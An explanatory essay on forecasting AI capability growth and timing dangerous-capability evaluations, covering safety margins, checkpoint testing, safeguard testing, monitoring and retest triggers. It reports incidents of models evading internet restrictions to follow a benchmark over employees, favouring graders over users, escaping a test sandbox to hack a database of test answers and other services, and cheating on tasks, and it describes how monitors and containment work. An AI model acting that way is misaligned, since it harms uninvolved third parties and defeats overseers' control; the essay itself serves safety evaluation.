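Here *c* is the list of the model's three measures, *β* and *α* are numbers fitted to the data, σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 1, and *h* is a ceiling close to 1. Within a family of models, each measure rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the same formula can cover all of them.

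Ruan and colleagues generally fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted when models would start to succeed at several tasks where researchers had thought success came suddenly. On two sets of agent tasks, it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from that of much weaker models. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

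Ruan and colleagues used results from weak models to predict how much stronger models would gain on school mathematics problems from chain-of-thought prompting, and from sampling five answers and choosing the most common. Both predictions were fairly accurate. A developer could use this approach to estimate how much a known technique will help a new model before testing the combination. But someone must already have tried the technique on weaker models, so the approach can't predict the effect of a method that doesn't exist yet. Ruan and colleagues also leave fine-tuning and heavy use of computation per answer to future work, and these are two of the main ways a released model improves.

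The formula needs at least some models that do better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, considered tasks on which every available model is still guessing. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss *L*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text, and described its score as

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

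The score stays at the guessing level *B* until the loss falls below *E*, the point of emergence, and then climbs. Fine-tuning a model on the task moves this point so that weaker models begin to succeed, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small checkpoints on different numbers of examples *D* and fitted a curve of the form *E* = *k*(log *D*)^*a* + *C*. They then extrapolated it to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict how strong a model would have to be to succeed without fine-tuning.

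They fitted the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. On two benchmarks (tests of general knowledge and school mathematics), they could predict successfully from models with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge, but on the other two they needed models with about half. For a developer planning an improved version with four times the effective compute, that is barely enough warning on the first two benchmarks and too little on the others. They also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a difficult programming benchmark at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no larger model to confirm this.

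The experiment is also relevant to testing existing models. If a model scores zero when prompted, the margin looks as wide as possible, yet fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may be enough to bring the ability out. Testers should therefore fine-tune the model on the task before counting a score near zero as a large margin.

### Forecasting a score for a particular date

A developer who wants an estimate for next March needs a forecast that includes dates. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. Each started from either release date or training compute, and predicted the benchmark score either directly or through an intermediate measure. The intermediate measure was either a general capability measure like Ruan's or an Elo rating, which is based on users' choices between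 two models' answers.

They tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting later ones. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were as follows.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general capability measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

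Pimpale and colleagues used the release date and Elo ratings for their agent forecasts because this information was public for nearly all the leading models. An error of 9.5 points is good for a forecast of this kind but large for a safety margin. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, a 95% upper estimate has to add 1.645 × 9.5, or 15.6 points, to the prediction. The invented model has a margin of 16 points, which would leave 0.4 points for the predicted gain. Some test periods were only two months long, and errors over six months or a year could well be larger.

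The amount of elicitation matters even more than the statistical error. Pimpale and colleagues made a low forecast from agents with one simple scaffold and a high forecast that included the best publicly reported results. They predicted the following scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) and Cybench (hacking exercises).

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
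|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The two forecasts for programming differ by 33 points, which is unsurprising because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 33% with the forecasters' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The forecasters expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, and agents with the simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028. The gap for hacking is only 11 points, which they say is probably because far less work had gone into eliciting hacking ability. A developer who treated 11 points as the most that better elicitation could add might therefore underestimate what models can do.

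Scores published since then are an imperfect check on these forecasts because the low forecast applies only to the simple scaffold, while developers usually report results with their own scaffolds. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language-model scores, has to record which test variant each result comes from.

There is better evidence on whether forecasts are too high or too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks to place models on a common scale of capability. Forecasts based on its trend would have underestimated progress over the preceding year. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues gave a reason to expect such underestimates. They warned that their data came mostly from models that had improved through pretraining, and that models trained to use more computation per answer might improve faster.

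An upper estimate should therefore allow for a trend that speeds up. If the invented model's average gain were 1.5 times as large as in the past, its three-month upper estimate would rise from 47% to 50%, leaving no margin.

### Forecasting the upper edge

Most of these methods predict the score of a typical or leading model, so a developer still has to work out an upper estimate from it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated an upper limit directly in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They gathered scores for about 7,000 models, most of which other people had fine-tuned from a smaller number of pretrained models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed.

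They fitted an S-curve relating scores to the logarithm of compute. A score above the curve was penalized 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the curve follows the upper edge of the data. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, that edge was 54% on difficult mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

They then tested how long the curve stayed accurate by fitting it to models from one period and measuring what share of models from the following three months scored below it. On four of six benchmarks, that share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models scored above the curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, and the upper limit of mathematics scores kept rising.

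This is the most encouraging result for the margin rule, because it concerns an upper limit, covers later post-training and was tested over a period of about three months. It also suggests that one margin will not suit every capability. Pretrained models were close to that limit on knowledge tests but well below it in mathematics and instruction following. A test of whether a model knows dangerous facts may therefore need only a small margin, while a test of whether it can plan and carry out an attack probably needs a larger one.

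But an attacker can seek out the most dangerous models. Of 2,000 post-trained models, about 40 will lie above a 98% limit, and the attacker can choose from those. The people who made these models also weren't trying to make them good at hacking. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training could raise the best performance models reach with a given amount of compute. If it did, more new models than expected would lie above their curve. A developer can use that count as a warning, but only after the improved models exist.

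### One model and its successors

Most of the evidence on trends compares each new model with the last. A developer releasing one model needs to know how much that model will improve, which is usually a smaller number. Let *w*₀, *m*₀ and *b*₀ be the tested weights, method and budget, and *w*₁, *m*₁ and *b*₁ those of the best model six months later. The trend across models is

*S*(*w*₁, *m*₁, *b*₁) − *S*(*w*₀, *m*₀, *b*₀)
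= [*S*(*w*₀, *m*₁, *b*₁) − *S*(*w*₀, *m*₀, *b*₀)] + [*S*(*w*₁, *m*₁, *b*₁) − *S*(*w*₀, *m*₁, *b*₁)].

A successor's lead over an old model's original score has two parts. The first is the old model's later gain from new methods and larger budgets, and the second is the advantage of the new weights. Suppose a model scores 34%, and its successor scores 52% six months later. If the old model scores 40% with the successor's scaffold and budget, then 6 of the 18 points are the old model's later gain, and the other 12 come from the new weights. Separating the two requires running the old model again with the new scaffold and budget.

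The full 18 points will often be a safe upper estimate for the old model, as long as customers can only send requests. But a group with a downloaded copy might gain more than that, because it can fine-tune the model specifically for cyberattacks, which the developer of the successor presumably did not do.

However, the trend across models is the right one for a decision about building the next model. METR used this trend in a version of the margin rule when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. It then asked how far OpenAI's models might get in the next six months.

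METR repeatedly resampled its data. From each sample, it estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting point for the current one, then projected the growth to April 2026. It started each projection about two months before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model by then. 97.5% of the projections fell below 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR took as its upper limit and which was about five times the measured horizon. Most other projection methods gave an upper limit below 20 hours. METR considered even 20 hours too low for a model to automate AI research or to survive on its own outside its developer's control, partly because agents had generally done worse in messy real settings than on tasks like those used to measure the horizon.

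METR limited the conclusion to six months and assumed no breakthroughs or unusually large increases in compute. It had been making such projections for only about eight months. Its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol can't confirm the projection, because the estimated horizon was either within the limit or far above it, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### Whether an upper estimate is possible at all

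Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot reliably forecast what future AI systems will be able to do. They mainly criticize the use of precursor capabilities, easier abilities that testers expect to see before a dangerous one. If a model can't yet find a simple software flaw, for example, a developer might conclude that the next model won't be able to carry out a full attack. That conclusion holds only if the simpler ability appears first, and early enough for testers to notice it and act.

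Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be smaller than the developer expected, so a model crosses it between tests. Or both abilities may appear together because they have a common cause, such as a better elicitation method, leaving no warning period. Testing more often helps only in the first case.

A defender of the margin rule can reply that a developer needs only to put an upper limit on later gains, not to predict them exactly. The invented model might reach 38% or 46% in three months, and the decision would be the same. The rule also doesn't depend on precursors if the tests measure the dangerous tasks themselves. A score rising from 34% to 50% has to pass through the values in between, although it may do so in a single week.

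The reply is incomplete, because Barnett and Thiergart also deny that evaluations can establish upper limits. But for misuse, testers who are better at elicitation than the attackers can establish an upper limit on what those attackers could do today, as Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle. The developer then has to add to that limit only the gain expected over a few months.

Their objection is strongest for that gain. Testing the invented model can't show how likely a new method is, so the estimate has to come from the history of other models. Zhang and colleagues' results show that this history can support good forecasts over three months on some benchmarks. Forecasts were worse in mathematics, where post-training was improving quickly, and many dangerous abilities may be more like mathematics in this respect. A developer can reasonably use the rule to support a claim that covers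 a short period and only customers whose access it can withdraw. For open weights, years of new methods would probably push the upper estimate past a threshold unless the model is already far below it.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a failed forecast is more serious when the danger comes from the AI system itself. If the threat is misuse, a developer whose forecast was too low can still discover the ability by testing thoroughly before release. But that test may come too late to prevent harm that the system itself causes during training.

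## Testing during training, before internal use and before release

If a system can cause harm during training, a test just before release comes too late to inform some decisions. A developer can stop and test at four points: before a large training run, at checkpoints during the run, before employees use the model, and before the public does.

### Before a large training run

Before pretraining starts, the new model doesn't exist, so testers can only examine its predecessor, train small trial models and make forecasts from the developer's plans. A large reinforcement learning run is easier to prepare for, because it begins with weights that testers can already examine.

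Suppose the developer of the invented model plans a successor with four times as much training compute. If ten times as much compute adds 20 points near the model's current score, as in the earlier example, four times as much adds

20 × log₁₀(4) = 12 points.

That would raise the score from 34% to 46%, even without better post-training or a better scaffold. The successor might still turn out weaker, but the developer should have stronger safeguards ready before the run ends. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly lists planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when to test, along with how easily a developer can reverse a deployment.

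Developers can use small trial runs to test the training process. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Such runs may reveal a reward that encourages cheating or a badly isolated computer. They are less useful for finding problems that appear only in stronger models. For example, a weak model may never find a security flaw in its container that a stronger model would find.

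The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

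Delay is probably least harmful at this stage, because the chips can do other work and there are no dangerous new weights to steal. The main drawback is that the developer gets its next model later, possibly after its competitors.

### Checkpoints during the run

During training, testers can load a saved checkpoint and give it tasks. But a pretrained checkpoint hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools, so it may fail tasks that it could do after a little more training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmark results may be uninformative before fine-tuning, and the low score METR got with pretrained GPT-4 suggests the same.

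Testers can briefly fine-tune each checkpoint before they test it. They can also measure how well it predicts the next token in scientific or technical text, using a metric called perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity can keep falling while scores on difficult tasks are still zero, so it can be an early sign of progress. But testers can't tell from perplexity which dangerous tasks the model will be able to do.

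Checkpoints from reinforcement learning are closer to a usable product, and comparing several of them can show when a behaviour began. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has done this kind of work with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the two organisations found models can increasingly follow the preferences of the grader that scores them over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Testing only the final version might have detected this behaviour but could not have shown when in training it grew.

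Training usually continues while the testers work, so their results are already old when they arrive. Suppose the developer of the invented model tests a new checkpoint every four weeks and each test takes two weeks. Just before a new result arrives, the latest result describes weights that are six weeks old. If the score rises by two points a week, a checkpoint that scored 34% could by then have become a model that scores

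34 + 2 × (4 + 2) = 46%.

At three points a week, the score would be 52%, so the model would cross the threshold before the testers could report it. The developer could test more often, use faster tests or pause training until the results arrive. If the run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle during a pause would cost $2.4 million a day.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

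A long simulated attack on a computer network, like those AISI gave to Claude Mythos Preview, takes a lot of time and computation, so testers may run it only a few times per checkpoint. Suppose an early checkpoint of the invented model completes such an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and one from a month later completes it in 6 of 10.

| Checkpoint | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
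|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| One month later | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The testers have good evidence that both checkpoints can complete the attack, if they have checked the successful runs for shortcuts. They have only weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 60%, testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

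Ten failures in ten attempts would be even harder to interpret. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and at 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Testers can learn more from the same ten runs by recording how far each one got. If the early checkpoint usually gets stuck halfway through and the later one usually fails near the end, that is evidence of progress even if both complete a similar number of attacks.

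Testers should evaluate the later checkpoint separately instead of relying on the earlier result, because its weights are different and they don't know whether it is equally capable or twice as likely to succeed. They should use the same scaffold and token budget for both checkpoints, as they would when comparing a model with its successor. They should also state which checkpoint each score describes, because a developer may use one product name for both.

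Outside groups often test a checkpoint that isn't quite the final product. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, describes the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex it tested in February 2026 as a "near-final checkpoint", representative of the released model. Whether such a checkpoint is representative depends on what the developer changes afterwards. A small adjustment to the model's tone probably won't affect its hacking ability, but another round of training on programming tasks might.

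### Before employees use the model

By the time employees start using a model, testers usually have nearly final weights and the scaffold that employees will use, so they can see how the model handles realistic tasks with real tools. Passing these tests supports letting a limited number of people use the model under supervision. It doesn't show what the model will do over weeks of ordinary work.

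In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, limited internal use revealed failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, employees asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The public benchmark it was using came with instructions to publish results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the employees'. Earlier models had given up when they ran into those restrictions.

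This was partly a failure of obedience, which dangerous-capability evaluations don't measure, but it also involved an ability that short tests could easily have missed. A half-hour test would have shown the model staying inside its restrictions, just as a test with a small token budget can make a model look unable to complete a long attack.

In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved. OpenAI's safety controls had mostly judged one action at a time. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole sequence, and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored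 limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The replay is weaker evidence than those weeks of use. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents, so the replay is like testing a model on the data used to tune it. The replay shows that the known problems became rarer, but a new kind of failure could still get past the monitor. OpenAI also acknowledges that the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

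Internal use is therefore also a test, although an uncontrolled one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, gives several reasons why the results of internal use are hard to interpret. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss some of them. Safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. The company's researchers also give the model different work than the public does, so a model that behaves well for them may behave differently for others.

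Employees also have access that outsiders lack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a malicious insider could misuse an unrestricted model or pass its weights to a foreign government. Models write much of the code for their successors. A model that made small, plausible errors in experiments could mislead researchers for a long time without doing anything obviously dangerous.

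A developer that delays or withdraws an internal model slows down its own research, including its safety research. An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer saw it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration". No law required OpenAI to do so. California's SB 53, which is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, both call for a review of safeguards before extensive internal use, but neither sets a minimum standard for those safeguards.

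### Before public release

Just before release, testers can finally examine the complete product, with its final weights, tools and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack.

- Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker on relevant benchmarks, the developer may not need to test further.
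- They can test whether the model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm. If experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, the test is whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory procedures.
- They can simulate a large part of the attack, for example by giving some novices access to the model and comparing how often they succeed with how often a group without it does.

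A simulation with people gives the strongest evidence but takes the longest, so the time between the final weights and the release date determines which of these a developer can do. In two weeks, testers can rerun automated benchmarks but would hardly have time to recruit novices, run a laboratory study and analyse the results. They would have to run the study on an earlier checkpoint and argue that the released model isn't much more capable.

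Short test periods are a particular problem for models that work for days at a time. If one attempt at a task takes three days, testers can complete only four consecutive attempts in two weeks. They can run more attempts in parallel, but they still can't observe what the model would do in a third week of work.

Even a long test can't reproduce the variety of public use, and the model may treat a test differently from real work, which OpenAI calls eval awareness. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about how graders would judge them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what it had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately measure the rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI thinks the difference may be partly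 due to what a model infers the test is about.

Delaying a model shortly before its release costs the developer sales and keeps a useful product from customers. The developer may have already announced the product and promised it to customers, which creates pressure to treat a borderline result as a pass. The delay also doesn't prevent theft of the weights or internal misuse, because the weights already exist.

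### With and without safeguards

To measure dangerous capabilities, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Suppose the invented model solves 34% of the cyberattack tasks when it attempts all of them, and the version for release refuses 19 out of 20. The released version would score about 2% and appear to be 48 points below the threshold. If someone found a prompt that got past the refusals four times out of five, the score would rise to 27% without any change in the model's ability to hack. A developer that had tested only the released version would have taken its refusals as evidence that the model couldn't do the tasks.

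*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing models both before and after safety mitigations, because people can get around a model's refusals and use the capabilities behind them. They can use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They can also fine-tune the model through the developer's own service. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them if the model is open-weight, can remove the refusal training.

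Developers may have to train a separate "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, for the testers. They often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier checkpoint that is as useful as the final model but doesn't refuse. The helpful-only version should be at least as capable as the released model on ordinary tasks, and testers can check this by giving both versions harmless programming problems.

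The released version needs its own test because testing the helpful-only version doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues explain what a developer can conclude from the two results together.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Consistently refuses | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards |
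| Dangerous capability found | Consistently refuses | May be safe through a restricted API, but not as open weights |
| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Not safe to deploy in any form without stronger safeguards |

The first row is the most optimistic, and it depends on whether the testers looked hard enough. Bowen and colleagues say that safeguard tests also give only a lower bound on harm, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks. A developer therefore has to allow for better jailbreaks as well as better scaffolds.

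Bowen and colleagues reviewed industry practice in March 2025 and found that few developers reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and Meta still recorded refusals in tests of models supposedly "without guardrails". Outside testers, including METR and the UK's institute, mostly worked with safeguarded versions, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

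Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's account of two models the company released in November 2026. OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted what they would refuse. Testing only the previous model's safeguards would not have revealed this. Each adjustment also changes the product slightly, so the last test of the safeguards has to come after the last change to them.

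### When the test itself causes harm

The version of a model best suited to measuring a dangerous capability is also the most dangerous to run. It doesn't refuse, has good tools and a large budget, and has been told by testers to attack something. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with no-guardrail versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model. According to Transformer, the models left the isolated environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

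METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Either way, the test harmed a company that had nothing to do with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident in Transformer to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

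The usual advice on elicitation doesn't account for this risk. METR's guidelines recommend strong scaffolds, generous budgets and no refusals, but each of these makes an accident more likely or more serious if the test environment isn't secure. A developer therefore needs to estimate the model's ability before deciding how secure the test of that ability must be. It could start with short tests, without a network connection, on a version of the model that still has its safeguards, and remove these limits only when earlier results and the isolation of the test environment justify it. The restricted tests would show whether the next test needs stronger containment, though a weak result wouldn't show that the model is harmless.

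The incident also showed that safeguards required only before deployment may come too late. OpenAI sets that requirement for models at the High level in cybersecurity, which included GPT-5.6 Sol. The July evaluation showed that a High model can do serious harm before it is deployed, at least when testers remove its guardrails and set it to hacking.

OpenAI responded by making its training and testing environments safer. It immediately paused research work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Previously, it had monitored mainly internal deployments and the largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least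 as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two steps can take an hour in total, which is short compared with a training run but as long as the model in the GitHub incident took to get around its restrictions.

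The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the evaluations it covers. For evaluations that use $100,000 of computation, that is roughly $20,000 that testers could otherwise have spent on more attempts or larger budgets. This seems reasonable for a cyber evaluation without guardrails. It is harder to justify for a multiple-choice biology test, and the requirement doesn't cover evaluations without tools.

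### Reviews at each stage

By November 2026, OpenAI had extended this approach to the whole life of a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend (alignment) and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by a large number of users.

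IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, explains why the protections change once employees start using a model. Models in training have no live connection to the internet. Employees may later let a model reach the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, so OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation. It has to rely more on the model's alignment and on monitoring that can step in quickly. OpenAI is also asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

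In a second incident, on 20 September, isolation also failed during training, and a model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. That is far faster than the monitoring targets, so most of any delay is now likely to come from noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

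These reviews require different evidence from a traditional dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer can sometimes release a weak model by arguing that it couldn't do serious harm, however it behaved. OpenAI can't make that argument about GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models from November, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity. It has to argue instead that its environments will contain the model, that the model will usually behave as intended and that somebody will notice if it doesn't. Capability tests are still necessary at each stage because they determine how strong the containment has to be.

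A review can also go out of date while the model formally stays at the same stage, for example if employees give it access to another system.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratory

Outside testers used to depend largely on the model version and dates a developer gave them. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs.

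| Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs |

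METR's access is the most relevant to the checkpoint problem. OpenAI's terms, quoted by the blogger Zvi, allow METR to sample from relevant checkpoints of the run, read records of training and evaluations, and design its own experiments. METR could therefore find out when a behaviour appeared and whether OpenAI's tests at that point missed it. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, so they can compare what a model does in each.

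However, none of the four is mainly measuring dangerous capabilities. Finding that a model rarely works against its developers doesn't show how much it could help an attacker who has stolen it. A regulator who wanted to know that would need someone with similar access to run cyber and biological tests on the same checkpoints, preferably on versions without refusal training.

The assessors also have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read internal Slack messages. She said only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who can help outsiders find things they missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors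 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers will then know that evidence is missing, although they may not be able to tell how important it was.

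Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first visit of only six weeks. According to Zvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and how test results affect release decisions.

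## What triggers a new assessment

After testing a model, a developer has to decide when to test it again. A fixed schedule can leave important changes untested for weeks. The invented model scored 34%, and its safety margin lasted about three months under ordinary conditions. If its developer retested only every three months, the schedule could miss new tools added in week two or a better scaffold published by an outsider in week five. A good trigger prompts a retest after changes like these without requiring a full assessment for every prompt edit.

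### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | Stronger models from larger or more efficient training | New scaffolds, prompts and larger budgets used with the same weights |
| Elapsed time | Any change, including one nobody noticed | Everything until the date arrives |
| A jump on a cheap screening test | Gains from any source, if they show up on the screening tasks | Gains that depend on methods or skills the screen doesn't include |
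| A material change to the model or its access | The developer's own changes, before they take effect | Other people's changes, and many small changes that add up |
| Evidence from use | Failures and misuse that no test included | Harm that comes before the first report, and use the developer can't see |

A developer knows how much computation it plans to use, so it can anticipate a compute trigger months ahead. Measuring the growth is difficult. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would infer it from a pretrained model's improvement on relevant tasks, but it described how to do this as an open research question. A developer that tracks only this number can also miss a large gain from post-training.

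A fixed schedule triggers an assessment even when nobody has noticed a change, but it is slow. If assessments start every six months and a change is equally likely on any day, the next assessment starts three months after the change on average, and then takes time to complete.

A screening test can run every week, but its scores vary by chance. Suppose the developer of the invented model screens it with 100 fresh tasks each week and orders a full assessment if the score is at least 10 points above the first result. If the true success rate stays at 34%, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points. Chance alone would produce a 10-point rise about 7% of the time, or three or four false alarms a year. With 1,000 tasks, false alarms would practically disappear. However, adding tasks doesn't help the screen detect gains from a newer scaffold if it still uses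 last year's.

A material-change trigger lets the developer test before making the change, but somebody has to decide what counts as material. Ten updates of two points each might all look too small to matter, yet together they would take the invented model from 34% to 54%, past the capability threshold of 50%.

Evidence from use includes incidents, reports of misuse and published results from outside researchers. It can reveal problems that testers never thought of, as OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model did. A lack of reported problems is much weaker evidence, especially for open-weight models, because their developers usually can't see how people use them.

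### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2025

Under its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic would test a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. As a buffer, the company wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months took time its teams could have used to make evaluations more thorough and improve their methods.

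The rule was still in force in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic would begin with a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky domains by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the last full assessment.

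A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment. Ideally, Anthropic would finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month.

The first condition combines a compute trigger with a screening test, because Anthropic would infer the growth from test scores. Anthropic measured the second in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements, so six months in which nobody found a better method counted the same as six months with a breakthrough.

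In the same document, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. This combined 4.2-fold growth from more training compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3-fold from post-training enhancements. Without post-training, growth is 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12-fold a year, so a new generation of models would reach the fourfold trigger in just under seven months. A finished model that improved only through post-training would take about 15 months to reach it, so the time condition is the one that matters for a model already in use.

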